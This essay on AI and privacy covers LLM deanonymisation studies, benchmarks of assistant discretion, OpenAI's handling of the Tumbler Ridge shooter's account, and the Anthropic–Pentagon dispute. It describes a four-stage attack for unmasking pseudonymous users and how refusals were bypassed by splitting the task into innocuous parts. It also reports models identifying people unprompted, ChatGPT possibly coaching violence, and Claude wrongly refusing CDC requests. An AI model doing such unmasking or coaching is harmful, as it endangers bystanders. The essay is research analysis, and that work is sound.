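To measure how well such an attack works, researchers need to know the correct matches, but finding them for people who are really hiding would expose those people. Lermen and colleagues avoided this in two ways. They collected users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They had a language model remove the names, links and handles, then tested whether the attack could match the accounts again. They also split individual Reddit users' histories in two and treated the halves as different people, so they knew which halves belonged together without knowing who had written them. They did not attack any truly pseudonymous accounts on either site, and they kept their code and data private.

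In the first experiment, an AI agent (a model that works through a task in steps with tools such as web search) received descriptions of 338 Hacker News users. It identified 226 of them correctly, named the wrong person for 25, and abstained on the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

precision = correct names / all names given = 226 / (226 + 25) = 90%

recall = correct names / all the people it could have named = 226 / 338 = 67%

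Precision measures how far the attacker can trust a name he has found, and recall measures how likely he is to identify a given person on the site. He can usually raise precision by answering only when he is more confident, but this lowers recall.

These profiles were easier to identify than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn pages are not hiding and probably talk more freely about their jobs and home towns than people who are. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figure may therefore be too high, but see no reason why a well-calibrated attacker should make more wrong guesses about ordinary profiles. Even if they are right, precision could be much lower for ordinary profiles. If the agent tried 338 people who were more careful, again got 25 wrong, and correctly identified only 17, its precision would be 40%, and most of the people it named would not have written the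 posts.

The researchers also tried the attack on people who really were anonymous. In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Participants had consented, but Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, criticised the company for emphasising the benefits of the study to them and playing down the risk of being identified. Li had matched scientists' accounts of their projects to published papers and identified 6 of 24. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the scientists. It named 11, and the researchers judged 9 of the names correct, a precision of 82%. Neither study had confirmed identities for the interviewees, so both relied on checking the matches by hand.

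### The four stages

To see what the language model contributes, Lermen and colleagues divided the attack into four stages: extract, search, reason and calibrate. A model first summarises what a person's posts reveal. A search then narrows the pool to a shortlist of similar profiles, and a model compares them and picks one or none. The last stage scores confidence in the match, so the attacker can set an acceptable error rate.

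The researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 active Hacker News accounts. For comparison, they adapted the Netflix attack, describing each user by 332 yes-or-no attributes such as cities and programming languages.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search by language-model similarity alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
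| With reasoning over the shortlist | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The jump from 0.1% to 45.1% exaggerates how much better the new method is, because the old one was never meant for prose. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of attack on the original Netflix data. Given two approximate ratings and a pool of 1,000 users, an agent running GPT-5 found the right person 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the classical method. With eight ratings, both were nearly perfect. Language models have made the attack somewhat better on tables, but their main effect is that it now works on ordinary writing, which is most of what people leave online.

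People who write more are easier to match. In Lermen and colleagues' test on Reddit film discussions, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for users who had mentioned one film in both halves of their history, and 48.1% for those with ten or more such films.

In all these tests the right answer was somewhere in the pool. A real attacker often can't know that. Let π be the share of the people he is looking for who have a match in the pool. Let r be the share of those people he identifies correctly and w the share he matches to the wrong candidate. Let f be the share of people with no match for whom he gives a name anyway. Then

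precision = πr / (πr + πw + (1 − π)f)

Suppose an attacker correctly identifies 50% of the people who have a match, names the wrong person for 2% of them, and names someone for 2% of the people who have no match. If everybody has a match, precision, the share of proposed matches that are correct, is 96%. If one person in a hundred has a match, precision falls to 20%, and the attacker must be much more selective about which matches to accept.

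Lermen and colleagues estimated that an attacker who accepted only the most confident matches could still find about 9% of the matchable people at 90% precision when only one person in 10,000 had a match. The evidence for this is thin. Those figures require a false-match rate of about one per million unmatchable people, and the experiment included only 5,000 such people, too few to establish a rate that low even if none were falsely matched.

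### Naming an author from one text

By November 2026, models could identify some anonymous authors without searching the web. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. One of the researchers had helped to run the conference, and he did this experiment alone so that his colleagues would not see the reviews.

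The model also correctly gave the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and 69% of those by users with more than 500 posts in the past year. On recent public texts, when it reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time.

This method depends on how much of a person's writing is in the model's training data. Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier model, failed to identify the author of any of 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it. Obscure people therefore keep some protection, at least until they write more. Well-known people have few ways to regain that protection, because deleting old posts does not affect models already trained on them, and having an AI rewrite a text only partially hides its author.

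A stranger may not need a person's name to learn about them. Attribute inference means working out facts a person never stated from what they did say. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a blogger who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, mentions the price of a bra size, and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A language model can conclude that the blogger is a woman in Melbourne aged between 45 and 50. The paper's own system instead starts with little more than a name and an employer or university, and compiles a profile that is over 90% accurate within ten minutes for under $3.

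### Public facts and private people

The adversary here is easy to describe, but it is harder to say whose system should keep him out. DP-3T's designers could keep contact data off the server, but a forum has to host its users' posts. The forum can limit bulk copying, and the company that runs the model can look for misuse. But the person harmed isn't part of the conversation with the model and may have no dealings with that company.

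Alignment in Christiano's sense doesn't cover this harm either. If a stalker asks who runs an account and the model tries its best to find out, the model is aligned with the stalker. If the principal is instead the developer, and the developer forbids stalking, the model is misaligned only if it could tell what was happening. But the individual steps look innocent, because people often ask models to summarise comments or compare two descriptions.

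Under contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, the stalker can do wrong even if every fact he used was public, because information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) summarises the account as holding that whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on the context and the people involved, not on secrecy alone. To analyse strangers who use AI to build profiles, Chen and colleagues apply the account's five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes).

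For example, a nurse might post under one username about her garden, her ward and her recovery from alcoholism. Other people in recovery read her posts and know her only by that username. Someone then has an agent work out her name and sends the posts to her manager. The subject is still the nurse and the information still concerns her drinking, but the recipient is now her employer, and the terms on which she wrote no longer hold. The agent also inferred that the account was hers, which was never public, by combining details that were harmless separately. Chen and colleagues call this the mosaic effect.

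Ko and colleagues gave an agent 40 search histories from a set that AOL published in 2006 without names. The agent identified 10 of the people, and the researchers confirmed those identifications from public evidence. They point out that once a history has a name attached, searches about illness or debt become part of that person's biography.

Contextual integrity works best where people agree about the norms. A man who sends death threats from an anonymous account has little basis for objecting that identifying him violates the forum's norms. His victims might reasonably want a model's help, and the nurse's manager might claim that patients' safety comes first. People can use Nissenbaum's framework to work out which details matter in such a dispute, but they still have to decide it themselves.

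### Where privacy researchers have looked

Mireshghallah and Li sort privacy incidents by who gets hurt, who sees the data and what the model does.

| Incident | Victim | Who sees the data | Role of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model repeats its training data | User, or bystander with public data | Users, malicious or not, or a bystander | Data store |
| Chats leak through the provider or through uninformed consent | User | Bystander, court or malicious third party | Not directly involved |
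| An agent leaks chats or documents while working | User | Malicious third party | Autonomous agent |
| Attribute inference | Bystander | Malicious user | Inference engine |
| Attribute aggregation | Bystander with public data | Malicious user | Search engine |

Identifying a pseudonymous person combines the last two. Aggregation can be damaging even when the fact is trivial. In one example, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of somebody's cat in a comment buried in a web page's code, and pets' names are common answers to password-recovery questions.

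Mireshghallah and Li then classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and found that 92% dealt with training-data memorisation or cryptographic protection against direct chat leakage, the first two rows of the table. The other three rows together accounted for less than 8%. The imbalance is partly due to timing, since agents that could search the web hardly existed for most of that decade. It also reflects which victims researchers chose to study. The victim in the second and third rows is the user, whom a provider has commercial reasons to protect, while the last two rows concern only bystanders.

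Researchers have usually tested memorisation by checking whether a model will reproduce text from its training data. Much of this work overlooks that memorisation can also help a model identify a writer. When Claude Fable 5.2 recognises a reviewer's style, it doesn't reproduce any text, so a model could pass the usual test and still name the reviewer.

### Teaching models discretion

Alignment researchers would train the models themselves to be discreet. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, tested how well that works.

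The study used language models to write scenarios in which an assistant looks through a user's data and then acts, for instance by sending an email, and kept those in which the assistant leaked something sensitive. For each of 1,350 scenarios, people compared two possible responses. They marked whether each leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed, and said which they preferred and why. In total, 599 people provided 3,516 annotations. Pairs of annotators agreed about leaks 78% of the time, which is decent agreement on a question of social norms, but leaves many cases where a model can't satisfy everyone.

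The test used 200 of the scenarios. A response counted as clean if it neither leaked nor omitted anything important.

| Model and condition | Leaks | Omissions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.5, told to protect privacy | 14.5% | 17.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 10.8% | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, told to protect privacy | 22.8% | 16.5% | 64.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
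| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, after privacy training | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

Nemotron is a small model that anyone can download. To train it, Tamber and colleagues had it write several responses to each scenario. A second copy of the model used the human annotations for that scenario to compare the responses in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it judged better. Leaks fell by about half, and omissions fell slightly even though the easiest way to avoid leaks is to leave out useful information. When the researchers instead used a reward model trained to predict the annotators' judgements, leaks fell about as far but omissions rose to 62%.

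These figures show that discretion can be measured and that training can improve it, though two thirds of the trained model's responses still had something wrong. They don't show how often assistants leak in ordinary use, because the researchers selected scenarios that caused leaks, and language models did the grading.

An assistant can also reveal a secret without naming it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that books a hotel for a user with diabetes. Its message never mentions diabetes but asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. In the paper's threat model, the person who receives the message is the honest-but-curious party.

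The benchmark has 950 cases. Each combines an invented person, a sensitive attribute such as pregnancy, religion or debt, and a routine task such as arranging a meal. Huang and colleagues measured leakage only in cases where the task could be done without considering the attribute. Another language model read the assistant's reply and offered up to three guesses about the user. To allow for lucky guesses, the researchers subtracted that model's success rate on replies written without the sensitive records.

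When told not to overshare, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash stated the attribute outright in fewer than 1% of cases, but the simulated recipient could still infer it in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3% of cases, respectively. A case counted as a leak if any of five sampled replies gave the attribute away, so the risk from a single email is lower. Letting GPT-6.1 Sol reason for longer did not reliably reduce leaks.

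Often a small change would have been enough, since the assistant could ask whether the room has a fridge without saying why, or check with the user before sending anything revealing. Huang and colleagues also suggest withholding irrelevant records from the assistant, which applies data minimisation inside the user's own software.

### When the purpose is hidden

In both benchmarks, the assistant has rough information about who will read its message and why, and its user would prefer to keep the secret. Someone trying to unmask an account wants to expose the secret, and he controls what information the model has about him. A forum moderator might ask whether a new account belongs to a harasser she banned last week, and a stalker posing as a moderator can ask the same question. In Nissenbaum's framework, the model has the subject and the information but must rely on the user's word for the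 recipient and the terms of sharing.

Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about refusals. Their agent refused or abstained on 22 of the 33 scientists, but they don't report how many of those were refusals. Li had already got around refusals by splitting the task into harmless-looking parts. The LinkedIn experiment used models from three companies, so none of the companies would have seen the whole attack. Desai and colleagues found that models rarely refused to name an author even when asked directly.

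A model can also identify someone without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave agents ordinary analytical tasks on data without names, alongside a second source that happened to overlap with it. Claude 4.5 linked the data to the right person in 16 of 20 cases, though no task asked for this. A filter that looks for suspicious requests would not have flagged these tasks. Instructing the agents to respect privacy reduced the linking but also made them worse at the task.

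*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence for instructions. Wen and Li created 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had discussed their lives openly on Reddit, and asked models with web search to identify those people. On a sample of 143 interviews that at least one model had solved, average accuracy was 75.1%. Instructing the models not to identify anyone cut it to 21.6%, a bigger reduction than any of the transcript edits they tried. Automatically masking names and places, a standard way to anonymise text, left 85.3% of the sample identifiable by at least one model.

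But the models were more reliable at withholding the name than at stopping their search for it. Of the answers that gave no name, 37% came after the model had found the name in its searches, and 58% still described the person in detail. One answer withheld a researcher's name but gave the field, two institutions and an unusual type of lectureship, which is enough for anyone to identify the researcher with a search engine.

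An attacker also has no reason to include such an instruction. A provider can impose one on its own service, but not on a model that people download and run themselves. Two of the five most accurate systems in Wen and Li's main test, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were downloadable models.

Refusals are still worth having because they may well stop a jealous ex-husband who asks a chatbot one question and gives up when it declines. He is probably a more common threat than an intelligence agency. Against someone more persistent, a provider would do better to look for patterns across many requests. Thousands of questions about whether two profiles belong to the same person would be worth investigating, although a company that removes duplicate accounts might send them too. The provider has to keep some record of what its users ask to notice such a pattern.

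## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the monitoring of ChatGPT users

OpenAI keeps such records, and its software scans conversations for signs of violence. In June 2025 the software flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff read the conversations and debated whether to tell the police. According to Mother Jones (2026), a US magazine, the company's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. The company banned the account instead of telling the police.

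On 10 February 2026 the account's 18-year-old owner killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She also killed five pupils and a teacher at the local secondary school and injured about two dozen other people there, then killed herself.

OpenAI contacted the police after the attack, and federal ministers called the company to Ottawa for an explanation. In a letter to the minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote that the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". She also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who come back had failed to detect the shooter, and the company found the account only after the shooter's name became public.

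O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible and would now consider a referral even if a user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She said the company would have referred the June account under the new criteria. She dated the work on the criteria to "several months ago", so OpenAI had apparently begun to loosen them before the shooting. Diab's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* reports that the company promised in March to re-examine old cases under the new criteria. If it had re-examined them as soon as it changed the criteria, it might have referred the account in time.

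Sam Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as Turki (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*.

The parents of a badly wounded girl sued in March, according to the Associated Press (2026). Families of seven victims sued in California in April, and thirty people who were at the school followed in September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their central allegation, that OpenAI's investigators judged the user a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but executives responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies that public relations influenced the decision. When the province filed its own suit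 on 21 September, no court had tested any of the allegations. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the other claims, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia.

### Two threat models of one service

Someone asked to make ChatGPT safe after Tumbler Ridge could reasonably draw either of these threat models.

| | To protect the public | To protect users |
|---|---|---|
| Protected party | Anyone a user might attack | Everyone who confides in ChatGPT |
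| Adversary | A user who is planning violence | OpenAI, and anyone it informs |
| What the adversary can do | Pass a plan off as fiction, open a new account, or stop mentioning the plan | Read and keep any conversation, misjudge it, and send it to the police |
| Defence | Scan every conversation, link accounts to people, and report early | Keep little, let nobody read it, and disclose it only when a court orders it |

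The same monitoring is a defence in the first column and a threat in the second. OpenAI has to scan everyone's conversations to find one dangerous user, and to report her it has to pass on something she wrote in private. Each change that better protects the public also makes OpenAI a more capable adversary of its users. For example, it could catch more users who return with a second account, as she did, if it required identity documents or compared writing across accounts, but either measure would make it harder for anyone to use ChatGPT anonymously.

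Conversely, if OpenAI had built ChatGPT on servers whose data its own staff could not read, it might never have had a flagged conversation to review in June.

The same user can be both dangerous and vulnerable, so an engineer can't avoid the problem by treating them as separate groups. Diab notes that police had made several mental-health calls to the shooter's home and that she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. Before the attack, she was also a young person in crisis, whom a confidential service might be designed to protect.

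### The base rate

Dangerous users are rare, so even an excellent detector will mostly flag harmless people. The figures below are assumptions, since OpenAI has not published real ones. Suppose one account in a million belongs to someone who is planning an attack. A detector has 99% sensitivity, which means that it flags 99% of those accounts, and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which means that it also flags one innocent account in a thousand. Then

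P(dangerous | flagged) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

The detector flags about a thousand innocent accounts for each dangerous one. Better sensitivity would hardly help, because the detector already finds nearly all the dangerous accounts. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million to bring the ratio down to one to one. That seems very unlikely, because so many people ask chatbots for help with crime novels.

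Human reviewers can read the flagged conversations and discard those that are fiction. Suppose the service has 100 million accounts, and reviewers with a low threshold report 90% of the dangerous accounts they see and 1% of the innocent ones. With a high threshold, such as requiring evidence of a target and a date, they report 30% of the dangerous accounts and 0.01% of the innocent ones. These percentages are also invented.

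| | Dangerous accounts | Innocent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| On the service | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged by the detector | 99 | about 100,000 |
| Reported under the low threshold | 89 | about 1,000 |
| Reported under the high threshold | 30 | about 10 |

Under the high threshold, three in four reports are correct, but 70 of the 100 dangerous users go unreported. Under the low threshold, the operator reports most of the dangerous users to police, along with 11 innocent people for each one. Under either threshold, the operator's reviewers read the conversations of 100,000 innocent people, though review keeps most of them from being reported to police.

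Which threshold is better depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that a flagged user is dangerous, B the average harm that a report prevents if she is, and C the harm that it does if she isn't. A report does more good than harm if

pB > (1 − p)C

For a flag that nobody has reviewed, this requires B to be about a thousand times C. B counts only the attacks that a report would stop. If police can stop one attack in twenty, B is a twentieth of the harm of an attack, and they would probably stop fewer if 100,000 reports arrived at once. C can also be substantial, although some people would accept the ratio because a pointless police visit may seem minor compared with a child's murder. According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson, OpenAI told a newspaper that referring users too often could distress young people when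 officers turned up unannounced.

This arithmetic is a good argument against sending every flag to the police, but a much weaker defence of what OpenAI did in June 2025, because people had reviewed that account. Courthouse News reports the plaintiffs' claim that about a dozen employees saw signs of imminent risk and suggested contacting the police. If even half of them did, p was surely far above one in a thousand, though we can't judge how far without the conversations.

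### The case for earlier referral

The province argues in its complaint that a single phone call to the police could have prevented the killings. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the lawsuit focuses on the failure to notify the police. Eby also wants a consistent national threshold at which AI companies must report people who are plotting violence, 620 CKRM reported.

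A ban is also a poor substitute for a referral. It closes one account and shows the user that the company is watching, but it doesn't warn the people the user might hurt. Threat-assessment experts told Mother Jones that attackers often get past such restrictions and continue to refine their plans (*Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting*, 2026). From the public's point of view, OpenAI read enough to worry about this user and then took a step that mainly protected its own service.

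Supporters of a legal duty to report can cite similar duties that already exist. Canadian doctors must report suspected child abuse, banks must report suspicious transactions, and internet providers must report child sexual abuse material. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are the people who profit from them. According to Global News, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI feared a precedent that would oblige it to report every such user and employ a team to do it. If that is true, OpenAI set its threshold partly with its own workload in mind, and neither the public nor users have any reason to accept that.

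### The case against routine reporting

Diab rejects the comparison with doctors and banks because judging whether someone will become violent requires facts about their history, state of mind and access to weapons, and a chatbot company usually has only what they typed. In this case the police knew more than OpenAI did. They had seized firearms from the household, and the lawful owner had petitioned to get them back. This weakens but doesn't refute the claim that one call would have been enough, since an officer who already knew about the guns might have seen much more significance in a report of violent plans than a company reviewer would.

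Diab also expects that a legal duty to report would lead companies to report anything doubtful to avoid liability. The extra reports would burden the police, and people who feared being reported would stop using chatbots to think through painful feelings. Some commentators have proposed sending reports to an independent agency with trained staff, as Canadian banks send theirs to a financial intelligence centre. That could spare many innocent people a visit from the police. But Diab points out that companies would still have to scan millions of private conversations to find cases for the agency. He would rather have governments negotiate voluntary standards with the companies.

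The law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, worries that a reporting rule for chatbots would spread to email, text messages and stored documents, and so to nearly everything people write. He accepts that, in hindsight, a referral would have been better than a ban. He wants companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and annual figures on what they disclose to the authorities. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law, told The Canadian Press (2026) that a reporting law is possible but that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable".

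Most of these critics and their opponents accept calling the police over some flags but not all. They disagree about where to put the threshold and who should set it. Geist's proposal would help with both questions, but outsiders would see only the rule and some totals, not whether staff applied the rule sensibly to a particular person.

Outsiders still can't check that for the June account. British Columbia asked OpenAI for the shooter's chat history, and Weichel reports that the company refused. The province's privacy commissioner, who is investigating separately, ordered OpenAI to produce documents. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). There may be sound legal reasons for both decisions. Still, a company that can read a user's conversations,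 send them to the police and withhold them from a government has a lot of control over what counts as confidential.

### What a better model would have changed

ChatGPT itself may have behaved badly. In September, *Mother Jones* published what it says were some of the shooter's conversations with the chatbot. It did not disclose its sources. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) says the article drew attention to the chatbot's possible role in coaching her. The federal government said the article raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026). If the account is accurate, the model did things OpenAI's policies forbid, and an alignment researcher would have plenty to investigate.

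If ChatGPT had instead refused to help, urged her to talk to somebody and given her the number of a crisis line, that might have mattered a great deal, and she might even have called. But if she had written the same things, the software could still have flagged them and the staff would have faced the same decision. The families accuse OpenAI of aiding the attack and of failing to warn the police. Good behaviour by the model would address only the first accusation.

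Better alignment would also do little for the innocent users. A novelist asks for help with a scene about a school shooting, and ChatGPT gives her the help that she and OpenAI want. The detector flags the scene, an employee reads her draft, and if the threshold is low enough, a police officer visits her home, even though the model has done nothing wrong. A more sympathetic model could make the problem worse, because people may confide more in it, which would give the operator more to read.

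A model trained to make the referral decision itself might make fewer mistakes than a filter, because it can ask a follow-up question, while a filter can only score the text. But the model would still need a threshold, and alignment in Christiano's sense doesn't specify one. A model aligned with the shooter would have kept her secret, while one perfectly aligned with OpenAI in June 2025 would have applied the company's threshold at the time and, by OpenAI's account of that threshold, would not have called the police.

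### Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced a bill on 10 June 2026 that treats a chatbot's behaviour and the company's dealings with the police separately. The government summarises the bill's duties for chatbot services in *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, and Parliament has published the bill's text. Companies would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot encourages violence. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.

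The rule on police is much weaker: companies would have to disclose only their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police and the number of notifications. JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) calls this requirement a direct response to Tumbler Ridge. The requirement is close to what Geist wanted, but the chatbot provisions contain no express duty to report anyone, so a company could apparently comply by stating that it has no criteria.

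Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a civil-liberties group, still expects more reporting to the police. In the Epoch Times article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, he argues that companies will have to monitor every conversation to know when to interrupt, and that fines of up to 3% of global revenue will push them to report doubtful cases. He also warns that police could receive private messages that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain.

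Neilson is right that the duty to interrupt requires a system that examines everything users write. But the chatbot already processes every message, so it could interrupt a user without an employee reading anything or the company keeping a record. A mistake would also do much less harm. The novelist would lose a few minutes to an irrelevant message about a helpline, which makes a thousand false alarms for each real one easier to defend. An interruption warns nobody else, though, and a user set on violence can ignore it.

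By 5 December 2026 a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left on the bill and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

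## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over permitted uses

OpenAI decided for itself how dangerous a user had to seem before it called the police. In February 2026, the month of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Anthropic and the US government were arguing over whether an AI company may limit how a government uses its model. The government was the customer in this dispute, and some of the people who might need protection from it were its own citizens.

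### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a special version called Claude Gov. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

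Government users had looser terms than the public. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike by itself. The Pentagon didn't treat these terms as a security problem at the time. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

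In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's new name for the defence secretary), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

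Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security, and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how a company could be both a supply-chain risk and essential to national security.

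Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Huamani's *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal* (2026). On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes. The following morning his negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

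### What each side feared

In Anthropic's threat model, the customer was the adversary. The Pentagon ran Claude on its own systems, where Anthropic couldn't see the prompts, so it could use an obedient model against anyone it chose. Amodei justified the two prohibitions differently. On surveillance, he wrote that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He may have been thinking of abilities like the one shown in the experiments where models cheaply linked pseudonymous comments to real people. If the law restricts how officials collect each fact but not how they combine facts, a promise to obey the law doesn't prevent them from identifying people this way.

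Amodei's main argument about weapons was that Claude wasn't reliable enough. A well-intentioned commander could still kill the wrong people if the model misidentified them, so this objection doesn't depend on distrusting the Pentagon.

In the Pentagon's threat model, the adversary was the supplier, Anthropic, and the people to be protected were the troops who would depend on Claude. Michael wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. Two incidents made this worry more concrete. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply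 Label* (2026), media reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

In the litigation, Anthropic answered the fear of a remote off switch with evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government did not rebut this evidence but shifted its argument to future versions, which Anthropic might train to behave differently. This argument is stronger because the Pentagon can't use the same model forever while its rivals' models improve.

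The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each version before they use it. But testing is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. Suppose a new version wrongly refuses one legitimate request in 10,000. The probability that 10,000 independent tests all miss the fault is

(1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 37%

A supplier who wanted to hide a refusal could tie it to circumstances that the testers were unlikely to try, and then more tests of the same kind would hardly help. (Covert tampering of this sort is the subject of a later section.)

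Lin replied that many of the Pentagon's other software suppliers could do the same. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether the company could be trusted. Anthropic seems unlikely to commit sabotage, since it announced in advance what it wouldn't allow.

But a supplier can endanger troops without intending to. Claude had refused some requests from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version, which had stricter safeguards. Anthropic fixed the problem, and nobody suspected malice. A similar mistake in a battle could kill people before anyone could fix it. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the appeals court on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI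 models shutting down unexpectedly".

The Pentagon's other objection was that an elected government should decide how its armed forces operate. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that says it filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeals court, argues that a supplier can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This objection would hold even if Claude never refused anything by mistake. Amodei partly agreed, saying publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he thought Anthropic could still decline to sell its product for two purposes, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

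### Why the two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts because Congress gave the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, exclusive power to review designations under the newer statute. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

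| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, from 2010 | Section 4713, from 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Much the same list, but ending in "otherwise manipulate" |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
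| Notice | Anthropic was entitled to a hearing first | A hearing afterwards was enough |

The first three rows show how the courts could reach different results on the statutes without contradicting each other. Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, rather than at openly insisting on a contract term. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority reasoned that "manipulate" in section 4713 could simply mean to control something skilfully, and "deny" could mean to decline to allow it. Anthropic fell under that definition because it trains Claude to decline certain tasks. The judges wrote that the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny reports that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, the narrower law.

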